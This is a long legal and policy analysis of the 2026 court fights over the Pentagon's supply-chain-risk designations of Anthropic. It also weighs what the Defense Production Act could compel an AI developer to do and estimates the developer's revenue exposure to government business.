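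The Pentagon had also skipped the law's safeguards. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of any, and his letters to six congressional committees left out the explanation the statute requires. The risk assessment came from Michael, the official who was negotiating with Anthropic, although Pentagon rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael replied that a reorganization had given AI assessments to his office, but Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon had never changed the rule.

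The government's best practical argument was that if the Pentagon ended only its own contract with Anthropic, Claude could remain, through subcontracts, in products that Palantir and others sell to the Pentagon. Judge Lin answered that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules already allow some limits on subcontractors. She did not show that those rules would have removed Claude from every contractor's product, though the statute required the Pentagon to consider them.

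For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech, and it argued that a silent refusal would have created the same risk. Judge Lin disagreed. The Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years while clearing Anthropic for secret work, and nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute was in the newspapers. Michael's memo cited the company's press conduct as a reason for raising its risk level. At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

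Judge Lin also found that officials had denied Anthropic due process by labeling it a security risk and cutting it off from federal work without first telling it the reasons or hearing its reply. With advance notice, Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to Claude once the Pentagon was running it. She relied partly on an August 18 D.C. Circuit decision about Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had put on a list of "Chinese military companies." The court held that Hesai was entitled to notice and a chance to respond.

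Judge Lin was not persuaded by Anthropic's claim that Trump's order to all agencies exceeded his constitutional powers, but she barred agencies from carrying it out because it was retaliatory. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth to ban all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The case in Washington concerned only the FASCSA designation. On April 8, three judges refused Anthropic's request to suspend it. Their order in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) left the legal merits for later and weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against forcing the military to keep using an unwanted supplier of critical technology during a war. The judges noted that Amodei had said the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. They also pointed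 to an internal memo in which he had described some of the Pentagon's statements as "just straight up lies." But they called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and sped up the case.

By the May 19 court hearing, the argument had moved from sabotage to trust. Sharon Swingle, arguing for the government, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, suggested that an unpredictable model from a supplier the government distrusted might be enough of a risk. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, sharply criticized Hegseth's decision from the bench.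 In June, while the case was pending, the Pentagon denied Anthropic's request to reconsider the designation, MLex reported.

On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Katsas writing and Rao joining him. FASCSA's definition covers "any person," so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" implies bad faith because it ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions. The majority disagreed, holding that the word does not always imply a bad motive. The definition uses it twice, once for what the person does to the product and once for the effect on its use. The judges reasoned that Anthropic deliberately controls how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, which made manipulation a "certainty" rather than a mere risk. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the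 Anthropic Ban*, Katsas accepted that the company acted with "noble intentions" but held that FASCSA is about what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons.

To connect this reading to Claude Gov, the majority relied on the worry about later versions, Anthropic's control over training, and past refusals that the company had since fixed, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports. It also accepted Hegseth's finding that the matter was urgent, which excused him from giving notice first. Anthropic received the written determination only on March 19, more than two weeks after the exclusion began, according to its brief to the court (Anthropic, 2026).

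On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

Henderson dissented, so only two of the four judges who have ruled on the merits sided with the Pentagon. Her dissent does not affect the designation's legal force.

### Where the courts conflict

The two rulings can both be right about the statutes, as the D.C. Circuit said, because Section 3252 refers to an "adversary," which implies hostile conduct, and FASCSA refers to "any person," which does not. The Pentagon could therefore accept Judge Lin's reading of Section 3252 and still use FASCSA.

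It is harder to say whether the majority read "manipulate" correctly, because there is a good textual argument on each side. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling while Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. Congress wrote "maliciously" next to one verb but not next to "manipulate," which suggests that it did not want to require bad motive in every case. But the neighboring verbs all describe things a buyer would not knowingly agree to, and the Pentagon had bought Claude with the red lines in the contract. The majority's reading also has no obvious limit, since every software maker decides what its product will and won't do.

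The courts conflict more directly on the constitutional question, because the First Amendment is the same under either statute. Both considered the same dispute in the same week, but they disagreed about what caused the punishment. This is partly because Judge Lin was also reviewing a ban that no statute supported and the two social media posts that attacked the company's ideology, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the formal FASCSA decision.

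Each court also had good evidence. Hegseth's threat supports the majority. He made it on February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to the contract term. Anthropic could have avoided the deadline by signing, without retracting anything Amodei had said. But the quarrel was already in the press by February 24, and Michael's memo listed hostile publicity among the reasons for the designation, which makes it hard for the government to claim that Anthropic's public statements played no part. Both the contract dispute and the publicity probably motivated the designation. If so, the outcome depends on who has to prove what would have happened if Anthropic had refused quietly, and Judge Lin put that burden on the government.

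### What is in force

**The four measures against Anthropic, as of late November 2026**

| Measure | What it ordered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of February 27 | All federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | Judge Lin has barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban of February 27 | Military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic | Void; the government conceded that he had no authority |
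| Section 3252 designation | Exclusion from the Pentagon's national-security systems | Void under Judge Lin's August ruling |
| FASCSA designation | Exclusion from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon | In force |

The government therefore needed to win only once to keep Claude out of the Pentagon. Contractors should treat the FASCSA designation as an active requirement, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Officials can ask them to certify that Claude is not part of their Pentagon work and to remove it if it is. Contractors may still use Claude for other customers, so a company that writes software for both the army and a bank can use it on the bank's project, though it may find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere.

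On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility or bad motive, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Judge Lin's ruling. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's broader argument that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

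On November 18, the government opposed Anthropic's request for rehearing and told the court that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). If so, the ruling concerns one supplier's unusual conduct. That is hard to reconcile with the majority's reasoning, which treats the supplier's motives as irrelevant and would apply to many ordinary products. A think tank aligned with Trump also opposed rehearing, in a brief that cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

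By November 20, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full appeals courts rarely rehear cases. But this case is a better candidate than most because the panel was split and another court issued a conflicting ruling.

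The California case could also continue. On April 2, the government appealed Judge Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. At both sides' request, that court paused the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, which it now has. National Law Review found no further action in the California case as of October 12. The Ninth Circuit would not have to follow the D.C. Circuit, and if the two disagreed about retaliation, the Supreme Court would have more reason to take up the issue. But a win for Anthropic in the Ninth Circuit would not by itself lift the FASCSA designation.

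### What a future administration could do with the ruling

A developer might train a model to refuse help with growing dangerous viruses. A military laboratory might lawfully want that help to test a vaccine, and the developer might refuse to remove the safeguard for fear that an unprotected copy would leak. Under the majority's reading, a defense secretary could treat the model's trained refusal as manipulation, find that it created a significant risk, declare the matter urgent and exclude the developer before it had a chance to reply.

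The developer could challenge its exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, but the ruling would probably come too late to prevent the damage. In Anthropic's case, the court declined to suspend the exclusion and took more than six months to rule. The Pentagon's order of March 5 gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude, a deadline that passed around September 1, more than three weeks before the ruling. FASCSA challenges go to the D.C. Circuit wherever the developer is based, so a California company can't choose a friendlier court for this claim.

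The Pentagon would not need a contract with the developer either, since its contractors might be using the model. The heads of other agencies hold the same power. A health department under a different president could use it against a company whose model refuses to discuss some lawful medical treatment. CCIA, an industry group that represents technology companies and backed Anthropic in court, objects to this widening and to the uncertainty it creates for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

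The government answers that a refusal does the same harm to a soldier who depends on the product whether or not the supplier meant well, and that the next version may bring new limits. The secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work, and a court can review those findings. Anthropic also keeps all its other customers. It went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, so it is hard to argue that the designation threatens the existence of any developer that keeps limits on its product. Congress can add a bad-faith requirement if it thinks the power is too broad.

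This is a strong case for letting the Pentagon stop using Claude, and nobody in the litigation disputed that it could. It is a weaker case for the designation, because a buyer can drop a product it finds unreliable without labeling the maker a security risk. The designation also removes Claude from contractors' Pentagon work. That may be justified if a contractor would otherwise build Claude into a system that has to work in combat, but it is harder to justify if the contractor uses it to draft routine reports.

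The required findings may also restrain officials less than they seem. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's definition all of them manipulate their products. Whether a developer becomes a supply-chain risk would then depend on how the secretary judges necessity and urgency, and courts are reluctant to overrule such judgments. The practical difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is that OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes."

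In November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was a risk because its terms prevent contractors from using Claude for things the Pentagon needs, such as "weapons development." But RedState's account of the September ruling lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed. Even if Michael had the terms right, his explanation extends the idea of a supply-chain risk well beyond sabotage, to a product that isn't useful enough, which is true of most products the Pentagon doesn't buy.

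Some limits on the power survived. The government has conceded that no secretary can lawfully order military contractors to cut all ties with a developer. Judge Lin's ruling also gives developers a retaliation argument when officials punish them outside FASCSA, and gives officials a reason to keep insults out of their announcements. An administration that wrote its memo first, avoided social media and cited only the contract term would be much harder to beat in court.

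It is still unclear whether a supplier can be excluded for limits that are only contractual. The majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude, but the red lines in its usage policy were only contractual. A developer could deliver a model that refuses nothing, keep its limits only in the contract, and argue that it had not manipulated anything. National Law Review's October analysis reads the ruling more broadly, as covering a supplier's efforts to restrict deployment, and on that reading contractual limits would be enough for exclusion. If the narrower reading is right, the safest course for a developer is to rely on contractual limits, the weaker kind, which an agency can break without the developer finding out.

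## Compelling a supplier: what the Defense Production Act can and cannot order

Excluding a supplier only makes sense for a buyer that can manage without it. If the Pentagon needs a model that its developer won't supply on acceptable terms, officials have to find a way to compel the sale. In February 2026 Hegseth named the Defense Production Act (DPA) as the way to do it. He then chose exclusion, and no DPA order against Anthropic has become public. No court has ruled on whether the Act can force an AI developer to sell a model, change it or hand it over. The best guides are the Act's text, the Commerce Department regulation that implements it, and older disputes about steel, chemicals and phones.

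### Which powers are in force

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, during the Korean War, and most of it expires unless Congress extends it. The Act lapsed on September 30, 2025, and that November Congress revived it until January 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The annual defense bill then extended it to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026), so it was in force when Hegseth made his threat.

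The latest extension of the Defense Production Act runs only to December 11, 2026. It is part of a stopgap funding law that Trump signed on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The December date appears in an August draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), and the Congressional Record (2026) shows that the bill the House approved on September 1 kept a division with that title. In October the administration was still using the Act, to put $150 million into gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. It is therefore safe to treat the powers as in force in early December.

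**The main DPA powers and the expiry date**

| Power | What it lets the president do | Expires with the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities (50 U.S.C. § 4511) | Put defense orders ahead of a company's other work and make the company accept them | Yes |
| Allocation (also § 4511) | Direct how companies use or distribute materials, services and facilities | Yes |
| Funding (Title III) | Lend, guarantee loans, buy and subsidize to expand production | Yes |
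| Information (§ 4555) | Require reports, records, inspections and sworn testimony | Yes, although its own wording adds two years |
| Liability protection and voluntary agreements (§§ 4557 and 4558) | Shield companies that comply, and let competitors cooperate under supervision | No |

If Congress misses the deadline, agencies can't issue new rated contracts, which carry a DPA priority. The law firm Haynes Boone, writing about the 2025 lapse, thought agencies could arguably still place new orders under rated contracts they had already signed. A developer with a broad rated contract might therefore still receive priority orders, but agencies couldn't place them with a developer that had no such contract until Congress acted.

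A long lapse looks unlikely. In late November the White House asked Congress for another stopgap, to March 31, and Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) notes that this would give the incoming Democratic majorities a chance to add limits on the administration. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* said another short extension seemed inevitable. Congress could also use the 2027 defense bill, which the House passed in July but the Senate had not debated by late October, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

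### How a rated order works

Suppose a company makes radios for fishing boats, and the navy wants 500 of them by March. An official first has to determine that the program that needs the radios is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The navy then sends an order with a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is rated. Most rated orders are marked DO, and a few of the most urgent are marked DX, which puts them ahead of DO orders. Under the Commerce Department's regulation (15 CFR part 700), the company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. If it accepts, it fills the navy's order first, even if the fishing boats have to wait. It also passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so its battery supplier has to put the radio maker's order first.

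The regulation forbids the company to charge the navy more than it charges comparable customers or impose different terms on it. The company must turn down a delivery date it can't meet and offer the earliest date it can. It may also reject the order on several other grounds. Three of them matter for AI:

- the buyer won't meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment";
- the company doesn't supply the item or perform the service;
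- the company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years.

Commerce can direct a company to accept an order even when one of these exceptions applies. It wrote the exceptions and can rewrite them, so they protect a developer less than a limit in the Act itself would.

Willfully disobeying an order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size, but an executive would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and defying the court would be contempt. A developer that thought an order was unlawful would probably refuse openly, and the dispute would reach court within days.

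The wording of the Defense Production Act requires the president to find a material "scarce and critical" only before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes that finding as a condition of every use of the priorities and allocation powers. The narrower reading fits practice better, because the Pentagon routinely places rated orders for ordinary supplies that are not considered scarce. For an order to a single developer, the president probably needs only to judge that it would promote the national defense, and courts would be slow to second-guess that judgment.

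### The power to ask questions

The government has used the DPA on AI developers once, to get information. Section 4555 lets the president require reports and inspect records or property when necessary to administer the Act. Administering the Act includes studying whether American industry can meet defense needs.

In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act in an executive order on AI. The order required companies training very large models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected them, and how the models did in safety tests. It applied at first to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. It also covered companies that owned very large computing clusters. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring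 quarterly reports, but it never finished the rule, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Critics argued that Biden had turned a power to survey industry into a way of regulating a technology. His administration reasonably answered that a government can't plan to use AI for defense, or defend against it, without knowing what exists. Nobody tested the question in court. As long as the DPA stays in force, another president could require the reports again by executive order, without a new statute. The reports would tell the government what a developer was doing, but they would not let officials forbid a training run.

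### Selling an existing model on its usual terms

Of the four things officials might demand, an order to sell a model the developer already sells, on its existing terms, is the easiest to defend. A model looks like a service when it is delivered over a network and like a product when a copy runs on a government network, and the Act covers both. Anthropic was already supplying the Pentagon, so it could not have claimed that it was unable to supply a model.

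The developer's constitutional objections are weak here. The government pays for what it gets, so it isn't taking property without compensation. A compelled speech argument would also be hard to win. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that cut off federal money to universities unless they gave military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Court reasoned that Congress could have required the access directly, because a school that hosts recruiters isn't endorsing them. By the same logic, a developer required to sell the army a chatbot expresses little about its own view of the army.

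The power would matter if a developer stopped serving the military, or if computing power ran short and the Pentagon wanted its orders filled first. It would not have given Hegseth what he wanted, because Anthropic's usual terms included the red lines. It is also much weaker against a model that the developer has trained but never released, because the developer could say that it doesn't supply the model or made it only for its own use. A developer with a worrying new model therefore has a legal reason, as well as a safety reason, to decide about military access before the first sale.

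### Selling the model without the usage policy

Hegseth's threat comes closest to a demand for the same model without the contractual limits. The government has a respectable textual argument for such a demand. Section 4511 lets the president require a company to accept and perform "contracts or orders" that he considers necessary for defense. The government can argue that if the Pentagon's order includes "all lawful uses," the company must accept that term, and that the product doesn't have to change. It could have quoted Judge Lin's later finding that the usage policy for Claude Gov was purely contractual, which means that Anthropic could have dropped the red lines without changing the model's weights.

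Anthropic would rely mainly on the exception for "regularly established terms of sale." The Pentagon would reply that the phrase means price, delivery and payment, and that Anthropic had no regular terms because it had negotiated a looser policy for the department than for ordinary customers. But every version Anthropic offered the Pentagon kept both red lines. Anthropic could also point out that the regulation's ban on discrimination protects rated buyers from worse terms than other customers get, and that the Pentagon already had better terms.

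The Act's text also gives Anthropic an argument. It lets the president compel a company to accept orders "for the purpose of assuring such priority," meaning priority over other customers. That language most clearly covers a supplier that puts other customers first, such as a radio maker that serves fishing boats before the navy. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what the buyer could do with the product after delivery, which the priorities power doesn't mention, and Anthropic wasn't putting other customers ahead of the Pentagon. The government answers that refusing to sell at all defeats priority more completely than selling late.

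A court could go either way on this demand. The company's reading of the priority language is better, but the government benefits from judges' reluctance to overrule a president on military supply during a war. In April the D.C. Circuit gave that concern great weight when it refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion. Constitutional arguments would help the company little, since the order would change its contract but not its model. They would help more if the company could prove that officials were punishing it for its public statements, as Judge Lin found in the exclusion case.

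### Retraining the model to remove its refusals

An order to retrain a model requires the developer to make something new. The government would first cite the provision letting the president choose "any person he finds to be capable" of performing, then add that the Act's definition of services includes development work as well as production. Anthropic would struggle to say that it never does this kind of work, because it trained Claude Gov for government customers and fixed refusals when agencies complained about them.

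History also gives the government limited support. During the Vietnam War, chemical companies made the herbicide Agent Orange under rated orders, to a formula the military prescribed, but they already made the ingredients. In March 2020, Trump directed officials to use the DPA to make General Motors accept a contract for ventilators, but the company was already working on ventilators with a smaller manufacturer. Neither case produced a ruling that the Act can force an unwilling company to design a product it objects to.

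The most useful exception for the developer covers items it doesn't supply. A Claude with its refusals trained out would behave differently from any Claude on sale. The D.C. Circuit's ruling supports this argument even though the Pentagon won, because the majority held that Anthropic controls how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. If trained refusals are part of how the product works, a model without them is a different product. The government would have trouble arguing in one court that refusals are a basic feature of Claude and in another that removing them is a minor adjustment.

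The Act also excludes "contracts of employment" from the orders a president can impose. Officials can order a company to retrain a model but can't order a particular engineer to stay and do it. Few people know how to change a frontier model's behavior without damaging its other abilities, and some of them joined Anthropic because of its safety commitments. If they resigned, the company could truthfully report that it couldn't meet the delivery date.

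The closest comparison is the dispute between Apple and the FBI in 2016. The FBI couldn't get past the passcode on an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would switch off the phone's protections against repeated guessing. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers. Apple refused. It estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and argued that making its engineers write and sign code the company believed to be dangerous was compelled speech. In a New York drug case involving another iPhone, a different magistrate judge refused a similar order. The Justice Department dropped the California case in March, after a third party unlocked the phone, so no higher court decided whether the government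 can make a company weaken its own product.

In both cases, the main objection is that the state wanted the company to build a version of its product without the safeguards. The Pentagon would start from a stronger legal position, because it would be using a law in which Congress expressly let the president compel companies to fill defense orders. The FBI was using a general law about courts that has no provisions on companies' products. But the FBI wanted Apple to defeat a protection on one phone for one criminal investigation, whereas a retrained model could serve thousands of users for any lawful purpose.

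The compelled-speech objection is stronger against an order to retrain a model than against an order to sell it. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado couldn't require a web designer to create wedding websites with messages she rejected. A developer would argue that it chooses what its model will and won't say, much as a publisher does, and that refusals like those of Anthropic's model express the company's values. The government would answer that it is buying a tool for its own use, that no reader of a classified intelligence summary thinks Anthropic is speaking, and that refusing to process location data is a function, not an opinion. The courts haven't settled whether a model's output is anyone's speech. Overall, the developer has the stronger case against a retraining order, mostly because of the regulation and the employment exception. The First Amendment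 is a serious but unproven backup argument.

### Handing over the weights

With a copy of the weights and enough skilled staff, the Pentagon could remove the model's refusals itself. The Act defines "materials" to include products and related technical information, and the government would argue that weights are both. It could also argue that the allocation power covers materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary.

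A priority order lets the government buy what a company sells, but the leading commercial developers don't sell their weights. Even Claude Gov, which ran on networks Anthropic couldn't reach, was a product for agencies to use, not a set of weights for officials to alter. The Act's information power lets officials inspect a company's property in order to administer the Act, and perhaps test a model, but it doesn't let them keep what they inspect.

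The Act's history weakens the government's case more. The original 1950 Act had a separate title that let the president requisition property for defense in return for payment, and Congress let that title expire in 1953. A court would ask why Congress needed a requisition power if the allocation power already let the president take what he wanted.

In April 1952, with a strike hours away and American troops fighting in Korea, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. The DPA still contained its requisition title at the time, but the government had not used it and had described the procedure as too slow for the emergency. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became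 the usual test of presidential power, which holds that a president is strongest when Congress has authorized his action and weakest when he acts against its wishes.

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) helps a developer only if the DPA doesn't cover the government's demand. If officials seized model weights without relying on any statute, they would be in roughly the same position as Truman when the Court ruled against his seizure of the steel mills. If they relied on the DPA, the company would first have to show that Congress never authorized the seizure. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading, which improves the company's odds.

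Even a lawful seizure would require just compensation under the Fifth Amendment, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. That would seldom stop the seizure, since courts usually let the government take the property and argue about the price later. The price could be very high, but the company would still have its own copy, so its loss might be small if the government's copy stayed secret and very large if it leaked.

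The DPA's seizure power expired in 1953, but Congress left a narrower one in another law. Under section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, the president can order articles that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, and take possession of a "plant, mine, or other facility" if the owner refuses. Congress wrote the section for factories, and it is hard to apply to a company that rents much of its computing from Amazon and SpaceX. Officials could hold the building and still have no one willing to run the model. Even so, section 18 doesn't expire in December, and it is closer to a lawful way of taking over a developer than anything that remains in the DPA.

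### Ordering a developer to stop

In a crisis, officials might want a developer to halt a training run or withdraw a model that has turned out to be dangerous. The priorities power can't do this directly, because it only puts some orders ahead of others, but the allocation power might. Under the Commerce Department's regulation, a "directive" can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or forbid it to use particular materials or facilities. The government has also used the allocation power to restrict sales. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep scarce masks and gloves from leaving the country without its approval.

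To control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting the normal market. The scarcity requirement fits FEMA's halt on mask exports, which was imposed because American hospitals needed the masks. An order withdrawing a dangerous model from the public would require the same findings, because it would control the model's general distribution. But a model isn't scarce in the ordinary sense, since another copy costs almost nothing, and officials would be withdrawing it because it is harmful, not because the army needs more of it. A court that held the government to the statute's wording would probably reject the order.

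Because computing power is scarce, officials could stop or at least slow a developer's training run without sending the developer an order. If the developer had reserved a large cluster of chips at a cloud provider for three months, the Pentagon could send the provider a rated order for the same chips over the same months, and the provider would have to serve the Pentagon first. The military would need a genuine use for the chips, and a judge who saw emails about stopping the training run would suspect a pretext. The order would also be a weak safety measure, because the developer could resume training elsewhere and a rival with its own chips could carry on. Other laws can work faster. Export law was the basis for the controls that took one of Anthropic's products off the market in June.

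Congress is considering two limits on the DPA. The Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would allow the priorities and allocation powers only in response to a formally declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. It had no Senate companion bill by mid-August. A proposed amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would also limit control of general civilian distribution to one year, with a single extension of up to 180 days. A president could meet the emergency condition by declaring a national emergency himself, but he would have to do so publicly before threatening a supplier. Hegseth's private ultimatum in February would not have met that condition.

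### Would the February threat have held?

People who think the threat was credible have a strong argument, because the Act lets the president decide what is necessary or appropriate for defense. Claude was already running on classified networks, officials considered it exceptionally capable, and the country was soon at war with Iran. The order could have required only a change of terms, without any engineering. To block it, a judge would have had to rule that a supplier's conditions outweighed the military's own view of what it needed.

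The opposing case is that Congress wrote a law about production and priority, and officials would have been using it to settle a policy dispute about surveillance and weapons. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have already stretched a wartime tool into a general power over the economy. His main complaint is about subsidies, but the same concern applies to compulsion. A court might also hold that Congress must speak clearly before a president can use an old statute to decide something this important. Judge Lin later saw an inconsistency between threatening to exclude Anthropic and threatening to compel it, which would have hurt the government's case here too.

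Judging by the Act's text, an order limited to the contract terms had perhaps an even chance of surviving in court, and an order to retrain the model would probably have failed. The Pentagon also had more to lose in court than Anthropic. It depends on rated orders for weapons and spare parts, and most suppliers comply without argument. A ruling that narrowed the priorities power would have weakened its position in every later dispute with a shipbuilder or missile maker. That gives officials a reason to threaten a DPA order and then not issue it, which weakens the threat against any developer that is able to wait. A smaller company with one large government contract might sign before a judge reviewed the order.

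## Estimating how much a developer depends on the state

How long a developer can hold out against officials depends on what it would lose in the meantime. Its contracts with the Pentagon are the easiest to count, and for the biggest developers they are tiny. Business with other companies that work for the Pentagon is larger and harder to measure. Some of what a developer needs from the state, such as permission to sell a new model abroad, doesn't show up in its accounts until officials withdraw it.

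### Direct contracts

Anthropic's July 2025 Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. That maximum was about 1.1 percent of the company's run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at the end of 2025, which was about $9 billion. By May 2026 the run rate had reached about $47 billion, and the maximum share had fallen to about 0.2 percent.

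OpenAI's contract had the same $200 million ceiling, but the Pentagon expected the work to take about a year. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, so the contract was worth at most 1 percent of that. OpenAI's growth since then lowers the share, though its 2026 agreement for classified networks might raise it.

Even these shares are probably too high, because a ceiling limits what officials may spend without committing them to spend it. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's contract, it set aside just under $2 million, or 1 percent of the maximum. Anthropic has since told investors that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. That figure includes civilian agencies, but it probably leaves out Claude use that agencies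 pay for through Palantir or a cloud provider.

### Business that runs through contractors

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, gave the California court much larger numbers in March, in a declaration quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*. He thought hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue might be at risk from Pentagon work alone. A contract capped at $100 million a year can't account for that, so at least half of it must have come through other companies. He estimated that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue across the whole business by "multiple billions of dollars."

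The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that Anthropic feared losing 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with worried questions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defense.

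That partner went further than the Pentagon's formal designation required. But contractors also had to consider Hegseth's broader ban, and many sell products in which Claude is hard to separate from the other components. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) describes canceled contracts, frozen partnerships and companies rebuilding products to keep their Pentagon work. The four associations that filed it supported Anthropic and had an interest in making the disruption sound large. Still, the judge found it undisputed that contractors had begun reviewing their use of Claude and that many were looking to end it.

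### Forecast and outcome

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, so its accounts are now public. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives $11.56 billion for the second quarter and $16.96 billion for the third, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first. Quarterly revenue therefore more than tripled over the two quarters after the Pentagon excluded the company.

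This doesn't prove Rao wrong, since sales might have grown even faster without the dispute. His forecast also assumed that all the government's measures would stay in force. Judge Lin suspended most of them 17 days after Anthropic sued, so they didn't last long enough to test his forecast of the largest losses.

The narrower forecast, that Anthropic would lose most of its Pentagon-related revenue, probably came true, because one designation is still in force. Anthropic hasn't published the amount. If it lost $500 million, a high reading of "hundreds of millions," that would be about 1 percent of 2026 sales, assuming fourth-quarter sales only match the third quarter's.

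Two other pieces of evidence suggest that the wider damage was modest. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the dispute. Investors can sue a company that describes a loss it has already suffered as only a possibility, so the wording suggests that no large loss had yet appeared. Mowshowitz, who thought third-quarter growth was disappointing, blamed unpopular models, a data-retention problem, stronger competition from OpenAI and perhaps the season, but not the Pentagon dispute.

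Rao's estimate in the billions was therefore reasonable given what the government had threatened, but it was a poor predictor of what happened. A company asking a judge for emergency relief has to show serious harm, so it has a strong incentive to choose figures from the high end.

### Ties that don't appear as revenue

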